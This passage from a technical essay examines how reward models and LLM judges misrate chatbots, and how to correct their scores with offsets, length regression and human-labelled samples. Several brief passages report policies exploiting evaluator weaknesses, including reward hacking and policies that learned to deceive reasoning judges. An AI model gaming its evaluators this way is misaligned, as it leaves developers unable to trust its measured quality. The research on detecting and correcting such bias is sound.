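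Shared errors would produce this order. Touvron and colleagues used the reward models' scores both to train Llama 2-Chat and to choose among its candidate versions in each round. They warned that the scores might favour Llama 2-Chat.

However, the drop from over 60% to 36% exaggerates the disagreement. Without ties, which the team also excluded when reporting GPT-4's verdicts elsewhere in the paper, people preferred Llama 2-Chat 53% of the time. Reward models almost never produce ties, so one that matched people's choice on every pair where they had a preference could still produce a win rate anywhere from 36% to 67.5%, depending on how it split the pairs that people called ties.

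The judges also saw different prompts. The reward models and GPT-4 graded answers to 584 helpfulness prompts and 1,586 safety prompts, while people compared answers to about 4,200 helpfulness prompts, more than half of them multi-turn conversations. The human result also depended on ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. Llama 2-Chat's win rate was 36% in the main test, where ChatGPT ran with Llama 2-Chat's system prompt, and 44% when ChatGPT ran without it. Because the set-ups differed this much, the gap between the judges' win rates can't be used to measure the reward models' bias.

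One reason Meta trusted its reward models was that the average reward rose with human ratings. Three annotators had rated a set of answers from 1 to 7, and the pattern held for both helpfulness and safety. Training on pairs of answers doesn't guarantee this, so the check was useful. But the published curves don't separate the answers by chatbot, so they could still have risen in the same way if the reward models had added half a point to every Llama 2-Chat answer.

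Touvron and colleagues also tracked the scores of a more general reward model, trained on a range of open preference datasets, and saw no divergence from the scores of Meta's own reward models. They suggest that repeatedly updating the models may have prevented divergence. But Meta's reward models were also trained partly on open preference datasets, so the general model was probably not an independent check.

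### Five reward models and one overrated chatbot

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, ran a broader test using Chatbot Arena ratings, which are based on people's votes. They had five open reward models score answers to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts from 24 chatbots with Arena ratings between 990 and 1285. For all five reward models, a chatbot's average score had a strong positive correlation with its Arena rating.

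The reward models scored a few chatbots far higher than their Arena ratings warranted. The clearest case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small Google model that other researchers had trained further on preference pairs using SimPO, a relative of DPO. Its Arena rating was 1216, but its reward-model scores sometimes exceeded those of much higher-rated chatbots. AlpacaEval's usual LLM judge also overrated it, giving it a win rate of 72.4% against a fixed baseline, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, which had the highest Arena rating of the 24 chatbots.

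To measure such errors, Zhu and colleagues compare two probabilities. The Arena ratings of a chatbot and a reference chatbot imply how often people should prefer the first:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((reference's rating − chatbot's rating) / 400))

The reward model's scores give its own estimate, which is the average over all prompts of

σ(chatbot's score − reference's score)

Call this average P̂. The *mismatch degree* is then

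|P̂ − P| / max(P, 1 − P)

The denominator is the largest possible error, so the measure runs from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini, the usual reference, had a rating of 1272, 56 points above the SimPO model's. This gap implies that people should prefer the SimPO model's answers 42% of the time, so the largest possible error is 0.58. Skywork's mismatch degree was 0.639, so its error was 0.37 and its estimate was 79%. The table gives the same calculation for all five reward models, assuming each error is in SimPO's favour.

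| Reward model | Mismatch degree | Implied preference for SimPO over GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.639 | 79% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 0.554 | 74% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.528 | 73% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 0.508 | 71% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 0.162 | 51% |
| Expected from Arena ratings | 0 | 42% |

All five reward models put the lower-rated chatbot ahead, though BTRM did so only barely. The prompts could explain part of the mismatch, since SimPO might do better on AlpacaEval's requests than on those that Arena's visitors type. But when Zhu and colleagues used Skywork to compare other chatbots with GPT-4o-mini, the mismatch was much smaller: 0.032 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 0.088 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.155 for Gemma-2-9b-it, the model that SimPO training started from. The SimPO training therefore seems to account for most of the overrating.

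SimPO was probably not an isolated case. When Zhu and colleagues scored all 228 chatbots in the AlpacaEval collection, the top 60 included many preference-optimised models, most with around 7 billion parameters. Many chatbots in the collection have no Arena rating, so nobody knows whether people would have disagreed with the ranking in every case.

### Where the overrating came from

*gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card* (Meng, Xia and Chen) lists the training data as "gemma2-ultrafeedback-armorm". The last part of the name refers to ArmoRM, an open reward model that chose the preferred answers. The five reward models in CHARM don't include ArmoRM, but they could still have overrated SimPO because they had learned from some of the same data as ArmoRM, which would be a form of preference leakage. Zhu and colleagues suspect shared datasets or training methods but don't trace the connection.

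A shared base model can't fully explain why reward models overrated SimPO. ArmoRM's full name includes "Llama3-8B", and three of the five reward models are also built on Llama 3 or 3.1. But RM-Mistral-7B overrated SimPO about as much as two of those three.

The training probably did improve the model. *SimPO* (Meng, 2024) reports that the model ranked first on Chatbot Arena among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The reward models may have correctly scored it above its starting point but misestimated the size of the gain. LLM judges can also give different estimates of such a gain. *SimPO* reports that labeling data for a Llama 3 policy with ArmoRM instead of PairRM, an earlier reward model, raised the policy's score by 9.0 points on AlpacaEval but by only 2.7 on Arena-Hard.

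### Correcting the scores with an offset

CHARM's remedy is to shift all of the overrated chatbot's scores by the same amount, Δ, chosen so that the average of

σ(chatbot's score + Δ − reference's score)

equals the probability P that the Arena ratings imply. Suppose that Skywork preferred SimPO by the same margin on every prompt. An estimate of 79% corresponds to a lead of 1.33 points, and the target of 42% corresponds to a deficit of 0.32, so Δ would be −1.65. Real margins vary, so Zhu and colleagues find Δ numerically.

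They then used the adjusted scores to retrain each reward model. SimPO and GPT-4o-mini each answered 20,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the researchers applied the offset to SimPO's scores. In each pair, they labelled the answer with the higher score after this adjustment as preferred. As a control, they also retrained each reward model on labels from the unadjusted scores.

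Skywork's mismatch degree fell from 0.639 to 0.03. This drop alone proves little, because the researchers had chosen the offset to remove the mismatch. The retrained model's win rates for Qwen2-72B and Mistral Large, two chatbots they had not used for the correction, also moved closer to those implied by the Arena ratings, which is better evidence.

Skywork also became somewhat better at judging individual responses. On RM-Bench, where a reward model must choose the better of two responses despite differences in style, its accuracy on chat rose from 68.7% to 73.9%. Its average across all four subjects rose from 69.9% to 71.5%, while the control version reached 70.0%. The five reward models gained 0.74 points on average, but BTRM, which had the smallest mismatch, lost 0.3. The correction therefore seems worthwhile mainly for reward models with a large mismatch.

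Training directly on human votes worked less well. After Zhu and colleagues trained Skywork on about 55,000 Arena votes, its mismatch degree was still 0.459 and its RM-Bench average had dropped to 60.4%. They point out that such datasets contain few comparisons with small research models such as SimPO. An Arena rating combines results against many opponents, so it can guide a correction even if two chatbots have rarely been compared directly.

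The offset does not distinguish SimPO's overrated answers from its other answers, so it turns narrow wins into losses even when SimPO may have deserved them. Before the shift, emojis appeared 2.38 times as often in preferred answers as in rejected ones. Afterwards the ratio was 0.61, so a bias towards emojis may have become a bias against them. Overrating also differed by type of request, with a mismatch degree of 0.894 for factual questions and 0.322 for mathematics. A separate offset for each type raised the RM-Bench average to 72.3%, compared with 71.4% for a single offset in the same experiment.

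### Reward models as teachers

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies which reward models produce chatbots that people like. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 human choices between responses from 20 chatbots on Chatbot Arena, along with tasks that have checkable answers.

To find out which benchmark results matter, the team trained nine policies that differed only in the reward model used. Llama-3.1-8B generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The team used each reward model to pick a preferred and a rejected response for every prompt, then trained a copy of Llama on those choices with DPO. They entered the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models in Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes in contests among the twelve.

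The table shows the results beside two of the benchmark's measures for the hard prompts in the human data. These are pairwise accuracy and the rank correlation between the reward model's and the voters' orderings of the 20 chatbots.

| Reward model | Accuracy on single pairs | Rank correlation across chatbots | Arena rating of its policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
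| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The original Llama-3.1-8B had a rating of 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no visible improvement. Accuracy on single pairs was the best predictor of a policy's rating, with a correlation of 0.71 in this table. The rank correlation across chatbots was almost unrelated to the rating (−0.05). Frick and colleagues found the same pattern in the full human data. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its accuracy on its weakest types of prompt. They suggest that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one area, even if the reward model performs well elsewhere.

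These correlations are uncertain because they are based on nine reward models. A correlation below about 0.67 would not be statistically significant, and 0.80 is the best result after the team searched over several measures. The team also trained only with DPO, so the results might differ under reinforcement learning.

The experiment tests how well reward models train a policy, which depends on choosing well between responses from that same policy. To evaluate finished chatbots, a reward model has to rank them correctly, and it can average over thousands of prompts. Skywork-Gemma-27B ranked the 20 chatbots more accurately than any other reward model in the table, although it matched voters on only 57% of single pairs and the policy trained with it did no better than the untrained Llama.

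Its rank correlation of 0.95 doesn't guarantee that it will evaluate new policies accurately, either. Frick and colleagues didn't publish the scores that the nine reward models gave one another's policies, which would have shown whether each one overrated the policy trained with it.

### High correlations and close rivals

A correlation across a leaderboard depends on how different the chatbots are. Suppose that their true ratings have a standard deviation of T, and that the evaluator misjudges each chatbot by an independent amount with a standard deviation of B, which averaging over more prompts can't remove. The correlation between the evaluator's ratings and the true ones is then

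T / √(T² + B²)

The ratings of the 24 chatbots in CHARM have a standard deviation of about 90 points. If B, the standard deviation of the evaluator's errors in rating chatbots, is 40 points, the correlation between its ratings and people's is 0.91. If the errors are normally distributed, the evaluator would almost never reverse two chatbots that are 200 points apart, but it would reverse two that are 20 points apart 36% of the time, however many prompts it graded. Among chatbots whose ratings have a standard deviation of only 20 points, the same evaluator's correlation would be 0.45.

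AlpacaEval's LLM judge shows this effect. Across the 24 chatbots, its win rates have a rank correlation of 0.93 with the Arena ratings that Zhu and colleagues list. Among the nine highest-rated chatbots, the correlation is 0.03. SimPO causes much of the drop, but the correlation among the other eight is still only 0.47.

Similar responses also make ranking harder for some reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that Nemotron's rank correlation with voters was 0.91 on English prompts but 0.67 on pairs of similar responses, while Skywork-Llama's rose from 0.88 to 0.91. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators 80.7% of the time when they called one response significantly better, but only 54.7% when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. Such pairs made up a larger share of comparisons as Llama 2-Chat improved.

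Earlier studies often compared chatbots of very different strength. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that win rates from LLM judges closely matched those from human judges across nine models. But a wide range of strength doesn't ensure a correct ranking. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to judge contests involving six chatbots, including GPT-4 and Alpaca, and found that the ranking from its raw verdicts could differ from the ranking based on human votes.

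When a developer compares a newly trained policy with its starting model, the two are usually close in quality. The evaluator's errors are also unlikely to be independent, because training has pushed the new policy towards whatever reward models overrate. SimPO and Gemma-2-9b-it were such a pair, and Skywork's mismatch degree between them was 0.582. A high correlation with Arena ratings across many chatbots is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator can measure the effect of training.

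### Arena votes as a standard

Human votes are also biased. On the hard prompts in Frick and colleagues' data, a baseline that judges answers by length agreed with voters 59.8% of the time, slightly more often than Nemotron-340B. Longer answers may often be better, but on the tasks with checkable answers, the same baseline averaged 46%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Meta's raters preferred Llama 2-Chat to ChatGPT on factual questions, but when the researchers read the comparisons, they found cases where both answers were correct and the raters had preferred Llama 2-Chat's style. Although style is a legitimate part of what people like, a policy can improve its rating through presentation alone, and an evaluator trained to imitate raters' preferences will give it a higher score for doing so.

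Chatbot Arena also publishes style-controlled ratings, which adjust for features such as length and formatting. When Frick and colleagues used these instead of the ordinary ratings, accuracy on human votes predicted the ranking of the nine policies slightly less well, while the measures based on correct answers predicted it as well as before. The policies trained with the accurate reward models therefore probably learned, in part, to present answers in ways that voters like.

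Arena ratings are also too imprecise to rank many closely matched models. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, each model's rating had a 95% interval of roughly 10 points either way, even after about 2,000 contests. This is precise enough to separate the policy trained with Athene-70B from the original Llama, but not to order the four policies rated between 1172 and 1176.

Ratings also change as new votes arrive. Between the two dates when Zhu and colleagues collected ratings, GPT-4o-mini gained 43 points and SimPO gained 62. This narrowed the gap between them from 57 points to 38 and raised the expected preference for SimPO from 42% to 45%. Repeating CHARM's correction with the newer ratings gave almost the same RM-Bench average, so the change was too small to matter for an evaluator that had estimated this preference at 79%. But a 19-point shift would nearly erase the difference between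 two policies only 20 points apart.

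## Corrections to reward-model scores and how well they work

Some corrections remove one known bias from an evaluator's scores, such as a preference for long answers. Others use human judgements on a small sample to correct the average score over a large one. Corrected scores, like raw scores, should be judged by how well they match what people think of the policies being compared, and a correction should improve that match.

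### Length control by regression

AlpacaEval's LLM judge compares a chatbot's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The judge originally favoured length so strongly that GPT-4 Turbo could beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time when told to give as much detail as possible, and only 22.9% of the time when told to be concise. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if both sides wrote answers of the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

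P(chatbot wins) = σ( a + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + prompt term )

The number a describes the chatbot's general strength, and φ describes how much verdicts on it depend on length. The tanh function makes the effect of extra length diminish as the difference grows, and the prompt term accounts for prompts that are harder for the baseline. The researchers then set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all prompts. If φ is 1, an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the other two terms add up to 0.2, the regression predicts a 72% chance of winning with the length term and 55% without it.

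The correction largely removed the length bias. The same instructions now moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 chatbots, though this improvement could be chance (p = 0.07). Open models trained with RLHF fell furthest in rank. The win rate of a Mistral model trained and sampled with the reward model PairRM fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, while that of Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about half as long, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%.

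Length-controlled win rates are still somewhat sensitive to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one Llama 3 policy's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when it wrote to different lengths. Part of such a change may be deserved, since a fuller answer can be better. The regression doesn't distinguish padding from substance, so if a chatbot writes more on the prompts where it has more useful information to give, the regression attributes its wins there to length.

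Length control also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but length control raised it to 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to the answers' shortness. A penalty that keeps the length coefficient φ small lowered it to 12.2%.

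### Biases that nobody has named

ODIN (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) corrects for length by training a reward model with two outputs, or "heads", that share the same internal features. Training fits the sum of the heads to the preference labels, while extra loss terms push one head to track length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. Developers then discard the length head. In the paper's experiments, this nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length. ODIN requires training a reward model, whereas a regression correction for length works on the verdicts of any evaluator, including a closed one.

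Both methods can correct only for biases that someone has already identified, though Dubois and colleagues point out that the regression could include other features, such as lists. In the statistical model described earlier, the shared error has a variance of 0.5 and the evaluator overstates the gain by 50%. If length accounts for 0.2 of that 0.5 and a correction removes exactly that part, the evaluator still overstates the gain by 30%.

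AlpacaEval's win rate for the SimPO-trained Gemma model was far too high even with length control. Length control would also do nothing about the news summaries that got high scores from every reward model by leaving out numbers.

### Correcting with a human sample

A sample of human verdicts can correct a bias without anyone knowing what it is. Count a verdict as 1 if the new policy wins and 0 if the baseline wins. The evaluator judges N pairs of responses, and both people and the evaluator judge another n pairs. The corrected win rate is

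(evaluator's average on the N pairs) + (average of human verdict − evaluator's verdict on the n pairs)

If the evaluator overstates the win rate by some amount, the second average is, in expectation, the same amount below zero, so the bias cancels. This holds however bad the evaluator is, as long as the n pairs are a random sample from the same population as the N pairs. The technique is called prediction-powered inference, and *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) applies it to model evaluation.

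In a hypothetical case, an evaluator gives a new policy a win rate of 62% on 2,000 pairs. On another 200 pairs, the evaluator's verdicts and human verdicts are as follows.

| | People prefer new policy | People prefer baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator prefers new policy | 86 | 34 | 120 |
| Evaluator prefers baseline | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 102 | 98 | 200 |

The evaluator gives the new policy 60% on these pairs and people give it 51%, so the corrected rate is 62 − 9 = 53%. The two agree on 150 pairs, or 75%. The difference between their verdicts is 0 on those pairs, −1 on 34 and +1 on 16, which gives it a variance of 0.242. The standard error of the corrected rate is therefore

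√( 0.236/2,000 + 0.242/200 ) = 3.6 percentage points

where 0.236 is the variance of the evaluator's verdicts on the 2,000 pairs. The 200 human verdicts alone would have given 51% with a standard error of 3.5 points. The correction removed the bias, but the 2,000 automatic verdicts made the estimate no more precise.

A weighted version does better. It multiplies the corrected rate by λ and the human rate by 1 − λ. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the best weight as

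λ = Cov(human, evaluator) / [ (1 + n/N) × Var(evaluator) ]

Here λ is 0.47, and the estimate is about 52% with a standard error of 3.1 points. Matching that precision with human labels alone would take 261 labels, so the *effective sample size* of the 200 labels is 261. Unlimited automatic verdicts would raise it only to 269, because the evaluator's bias would still have to be estimated from the 200 labels.

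The uncorrected 62% appears to show a clear win, with a standard error of only 1.1 points. But the weighted estimate has a 95% interval from about 46% to 58%, so it doesn't show which policy people prefer. Such an interval can be unreliable when there are very few labels. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recommends replacing the usual normal approximation with a bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the data.

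### How many labels an evaluator can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that for win-or-lose verdicts, no unbiased method using random samples can increase the effective number of labels by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the human and automatic verdicts. If two policies are evenly matched and the evaluator errs equally often in each direction, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one. An agreement rate of 75%, which Arena's own reward model reached on its users' votes, gives a factor of 1.33. The 62% of the public reward model gives 1.06. Multiplying the labels by ten would take an agreement rate above 97%.

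In ordinary chat, people disagree too much for an evaluator to double the value of a human label. Suppose an evaluator knew exactly what share of people would prefer each response. If two labellers agree with probability a and the policies are evenly matched, the squared correlation between this evaluator's scores and a single labeller's verdicts would be 2a − 1. InstructGPT's labellers agreed 73% of the time, which gives 0.46, too low for even this ideal evaluator to double a label's value.

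Dorner and colleagues derive a similar limit for tasks with right and wrong answers. If the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the answers of the model it grades, the factor is at most two. For example, the model's answers and the judge's verdicts might each be right 90% of the time. Even if the judge identifies every wrong answer, it also marks another 10% of answers wrong when they are correct. Half of the answers it marks wrong are therefore correct, and the factor is 1.8. The limit can be higher if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or if developers can train a specialised evaluator on plenty of data.

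Measured savings are even smaller. Boyeau and colleagues tested the weighted method on 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes covering 20 language models, using a few hundred votes as the human sample and LLM judges for the rest. They applied the correction to the loss used to fit Bradley–Terry ratings, which raised the effective sample size by 20% to 35%, depending on the judge. Dorner and colleagues report that gains in earlier studies rarely exceeded 50%. In their own tests, the possible gain reached twofold only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

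A high agreement rate doesn't limit the bias much. With 75% agreement, the errors could all favour one policy and shift its win rate by up to 25 points. The bias can also depend on how good the policy is. If researchers use a judge's own answers to a test as the answer key, a better model is marked wrong whenever it correctly answers a question the judge got wrong. Among models that correctly answer every question the judge got right, the best one then gets the lowest score.

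### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan claim much larger savings for *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They calibrate once, using a small set of reference labels to fit a non-decreasing curve that predicts the reference score from a judge's score. An optional first step also accounts for response length. They then apply the curve to the judge's scores for every policy's responses and check on a small sample from each policy whether the average prediction error is zero. If it isn't, they recalibrate for that policy or report no figure for it.

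The test used 4,961 Arena prompts and five policies. GPT-4.1-nano was the judge, and GPT-5 supplied the reference labels at about 16 times the cost. The method ranked pairs of policies correctly 94% of the time on average, and 99% of the time when it used all the prompts and had reference labels for 5% of them. Intervals calculated from raw scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

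Calibration improved the estimates of quality more than the ranking. Raw scores ranked 90.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 91.8% for the fitted curve and 94.4% once length was added. Four of the ten pairs included a policy told to give unhelpful answers, which should be easy to rank. Because the labels came from GPT-5 rather than people, the results show how well a cheap OpenAI model can predict an expensive one, but not how many human labels the method would save.

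Landesberg and Narayan put the cost of evaluating all five policies at $4.05, about 14 times less than the $55 cost of labelling everything with GPT-5. This doesn't contradict Dorner and colleagues' limit, which applies when each policy's estimate must be unbiased whatever the judge's errors. Landesberg and Narayan used the same 250 labels for all five policies, assuming that a score means the same thing for each. To check this assumption, they recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy. At 200 labels each, checking the other four policies would add $1.76, making the total about 9.5 times less than the cost of full labelling.

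The checks detected that the curve overestimated the unhelpful policy's quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate programming test, a check detected that GPT-4o-mini overrated its own code by 0.065. Smaller biases are harder to detect. With verdicts like those in the hypothetical case, a check on 200 pairs would detect a bias of 3.5 points only about one time in six. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,500 human verdicts, which would be enough to estimate the win rate to within 1.3 points without any evaluator.

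Another approach estimates how often the judge is right when people prefer the new policy and how often when they prefer the baseline, then uses those two rates to correct the judge's overall win rate. In the hypothetical case this gives 55% with a standard error of about 6 points, which is larger than the error from human labels alone. Landesberg and Narayan likewise found that the approach gave intervals nine times as wide as their own on Arena votes. But its bias stayed below one point when they changed the share of wins in the calibration data, while their fitted curve was off by 14 points when that share was 30% or 70% instead of about half. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) extends the approach by letting the judge's error rates differ between kinds of output.

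### Labels from the policies being compared

Human labels on an older policy's responses may not correct the scores of a new policy, even on identical prompts. In the worked example of best-of-16 sampling, the evaluator's estimate of the gain was 1.87, but the true gain was 1.25. If researchers had collected human ratings only for the starting model's responses, adding the average difference between those ratings and the evaluator's scores would leave the full overstatement of 0.62, because the evaluator's average error on those responses is zero.

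A curve fitted to the starting model's responses would instead underestimate the gain. Half of any difference in the evaluator's score among those responses reflects quality, so the curve would halve the gain to 0.94, which is 0.31 too low. Ordinary responses often score well because of the evaluator's private error, but best-of-16 doesn't select for that error. The same score therefore predicts a different quality after optimisation, and whether the curve overestimates or underestimates quality depends on what the policy learned to exploit.

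*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that during training, a reward model fitted to the starting policy's responses doesn't converge on the right parameters for the updated policy, however much data it has. It proposes retraining the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to old responses that the new policy would be likely to write. This improved summaries and chatbot answers, but reweighting can't add responses that the old policy hardly ever wrote.

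Landesberg and Narayan ran into this problem when they tried to evaluate new policies by reweighting a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's responses. Only 19% of those responses were typical of the 405-billion-parameter version. Reweighting ranked pairs of policies correctly 47% of the time, about the same as guessing, partly because of unreliable probability estimates. Generating new responses from each policy and scoring those worked far better.

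A calibration can hold throughout training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) follows a small Qwen3 policy through 100 steps of reinforcement learning and checks 25,600 of its answers against an answer key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout, so it never overstated how accurate the policy was. But the run was short. In the experiments where policies learned to deceive reasoning judges, scores rose sharply only after 700 steps or more. The questions also had definite answers. Without an answer key, only new human labels could have shown that the calibration still held.

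The labelled pairs must also be a random sample of the responses being scored. Boyeau and colleagues warn that their intervals may be invalid if the two sets come from different populations. Labels from early in training, from an easier set of prompts, or only from cases where the evaluator was unsure would break this condition. Researchers can deliberately label more of the uncertain cases, but they have to weight the labels to correct for how likely each was to be chosen.

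### What the corrections cost

Length control needs no new human labels, so researchers have little reason to omit it if they also publish the raw win rate. The number of human labels needed for a correction depends mainly on how close the policies are. For an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point lead over an even split, researchers need about 200 human verdicts, and for a two-point lead they need about 4,900. The weighted method lowers these numbers to about 150 and 3,800 with an evaluator like the one in the hypothetical case and ten automatic verdicts for every human one.

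Evaluators also tend to be least accurate where labels are most needed. Landesberg had GPT-5 directly compare pairs of responses to which it had given equal scores. Its choice matched the reference scores 94% of the time when those scores were far apart, but only 66% when they were close. When comparing evenly matched policies, 94% agreement would make human labels about 4.5 times as valuable, and 66% agreement about 1.1 times. Correcting a policy's average score doesn't help the evaluator choose between responses with close reference scores.

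Each new policy needs its own labels. Checking 24 versions of a policy with 200 labels each would take 4,800 labels, so developers will usually want to use the evaluator to discard most versions first. This is reasonable when the versions all optimised the same training reward and their scores differ widely. People should then compare the remaining versions, and the final win rate should come from a fresh set of labels.

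Human judgement is needed from the first round of selection when the policies were trained on different rewards and the evaluator is related to only some of those rewards. Otherwise, the evaluator's bias towards one reward could eliminate the best policy before anyone has read its responses, and correcting the scores of the remaining policies would not restore it.
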